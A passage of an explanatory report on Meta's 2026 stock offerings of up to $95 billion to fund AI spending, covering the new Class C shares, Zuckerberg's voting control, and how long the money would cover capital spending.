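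Meta could have raised the money without creating a new class of shares. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, found in the filing that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of stock before Zuckerberg lost majority control. But he told the committee that he would not support any large share sale that reduced his voting power. The new Class C shares also help him personally, because California may introduce a wealth tax that could cost him billions, and he could sell these shares to pay it without losing votes. An agreement with Meta limits how many he can sell.

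On 26 October, less than a week after the results, Meta launched two share sales worth about $35 billion. It offered $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares through forward sale agreements, which let a company fix the terms of a sale and deliver the shares later. The rest was preferred stock that must eventually convert into common shares. Meta also outlined a sale of about $60 billion of Class C shares, but it had not agreed terms and did not expect to start selling them before the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, included the Class C shares in the total, and Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, described the $95 billion plan as the largest share sale in Meta's history.

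The $35 billion would pay for about one more quarter of capital spending at the third quarter's rate. If Meta also sells all $60 billion of the Class C shares, the $95 billion would cover about eight months of spending at its expected 2026 rate.
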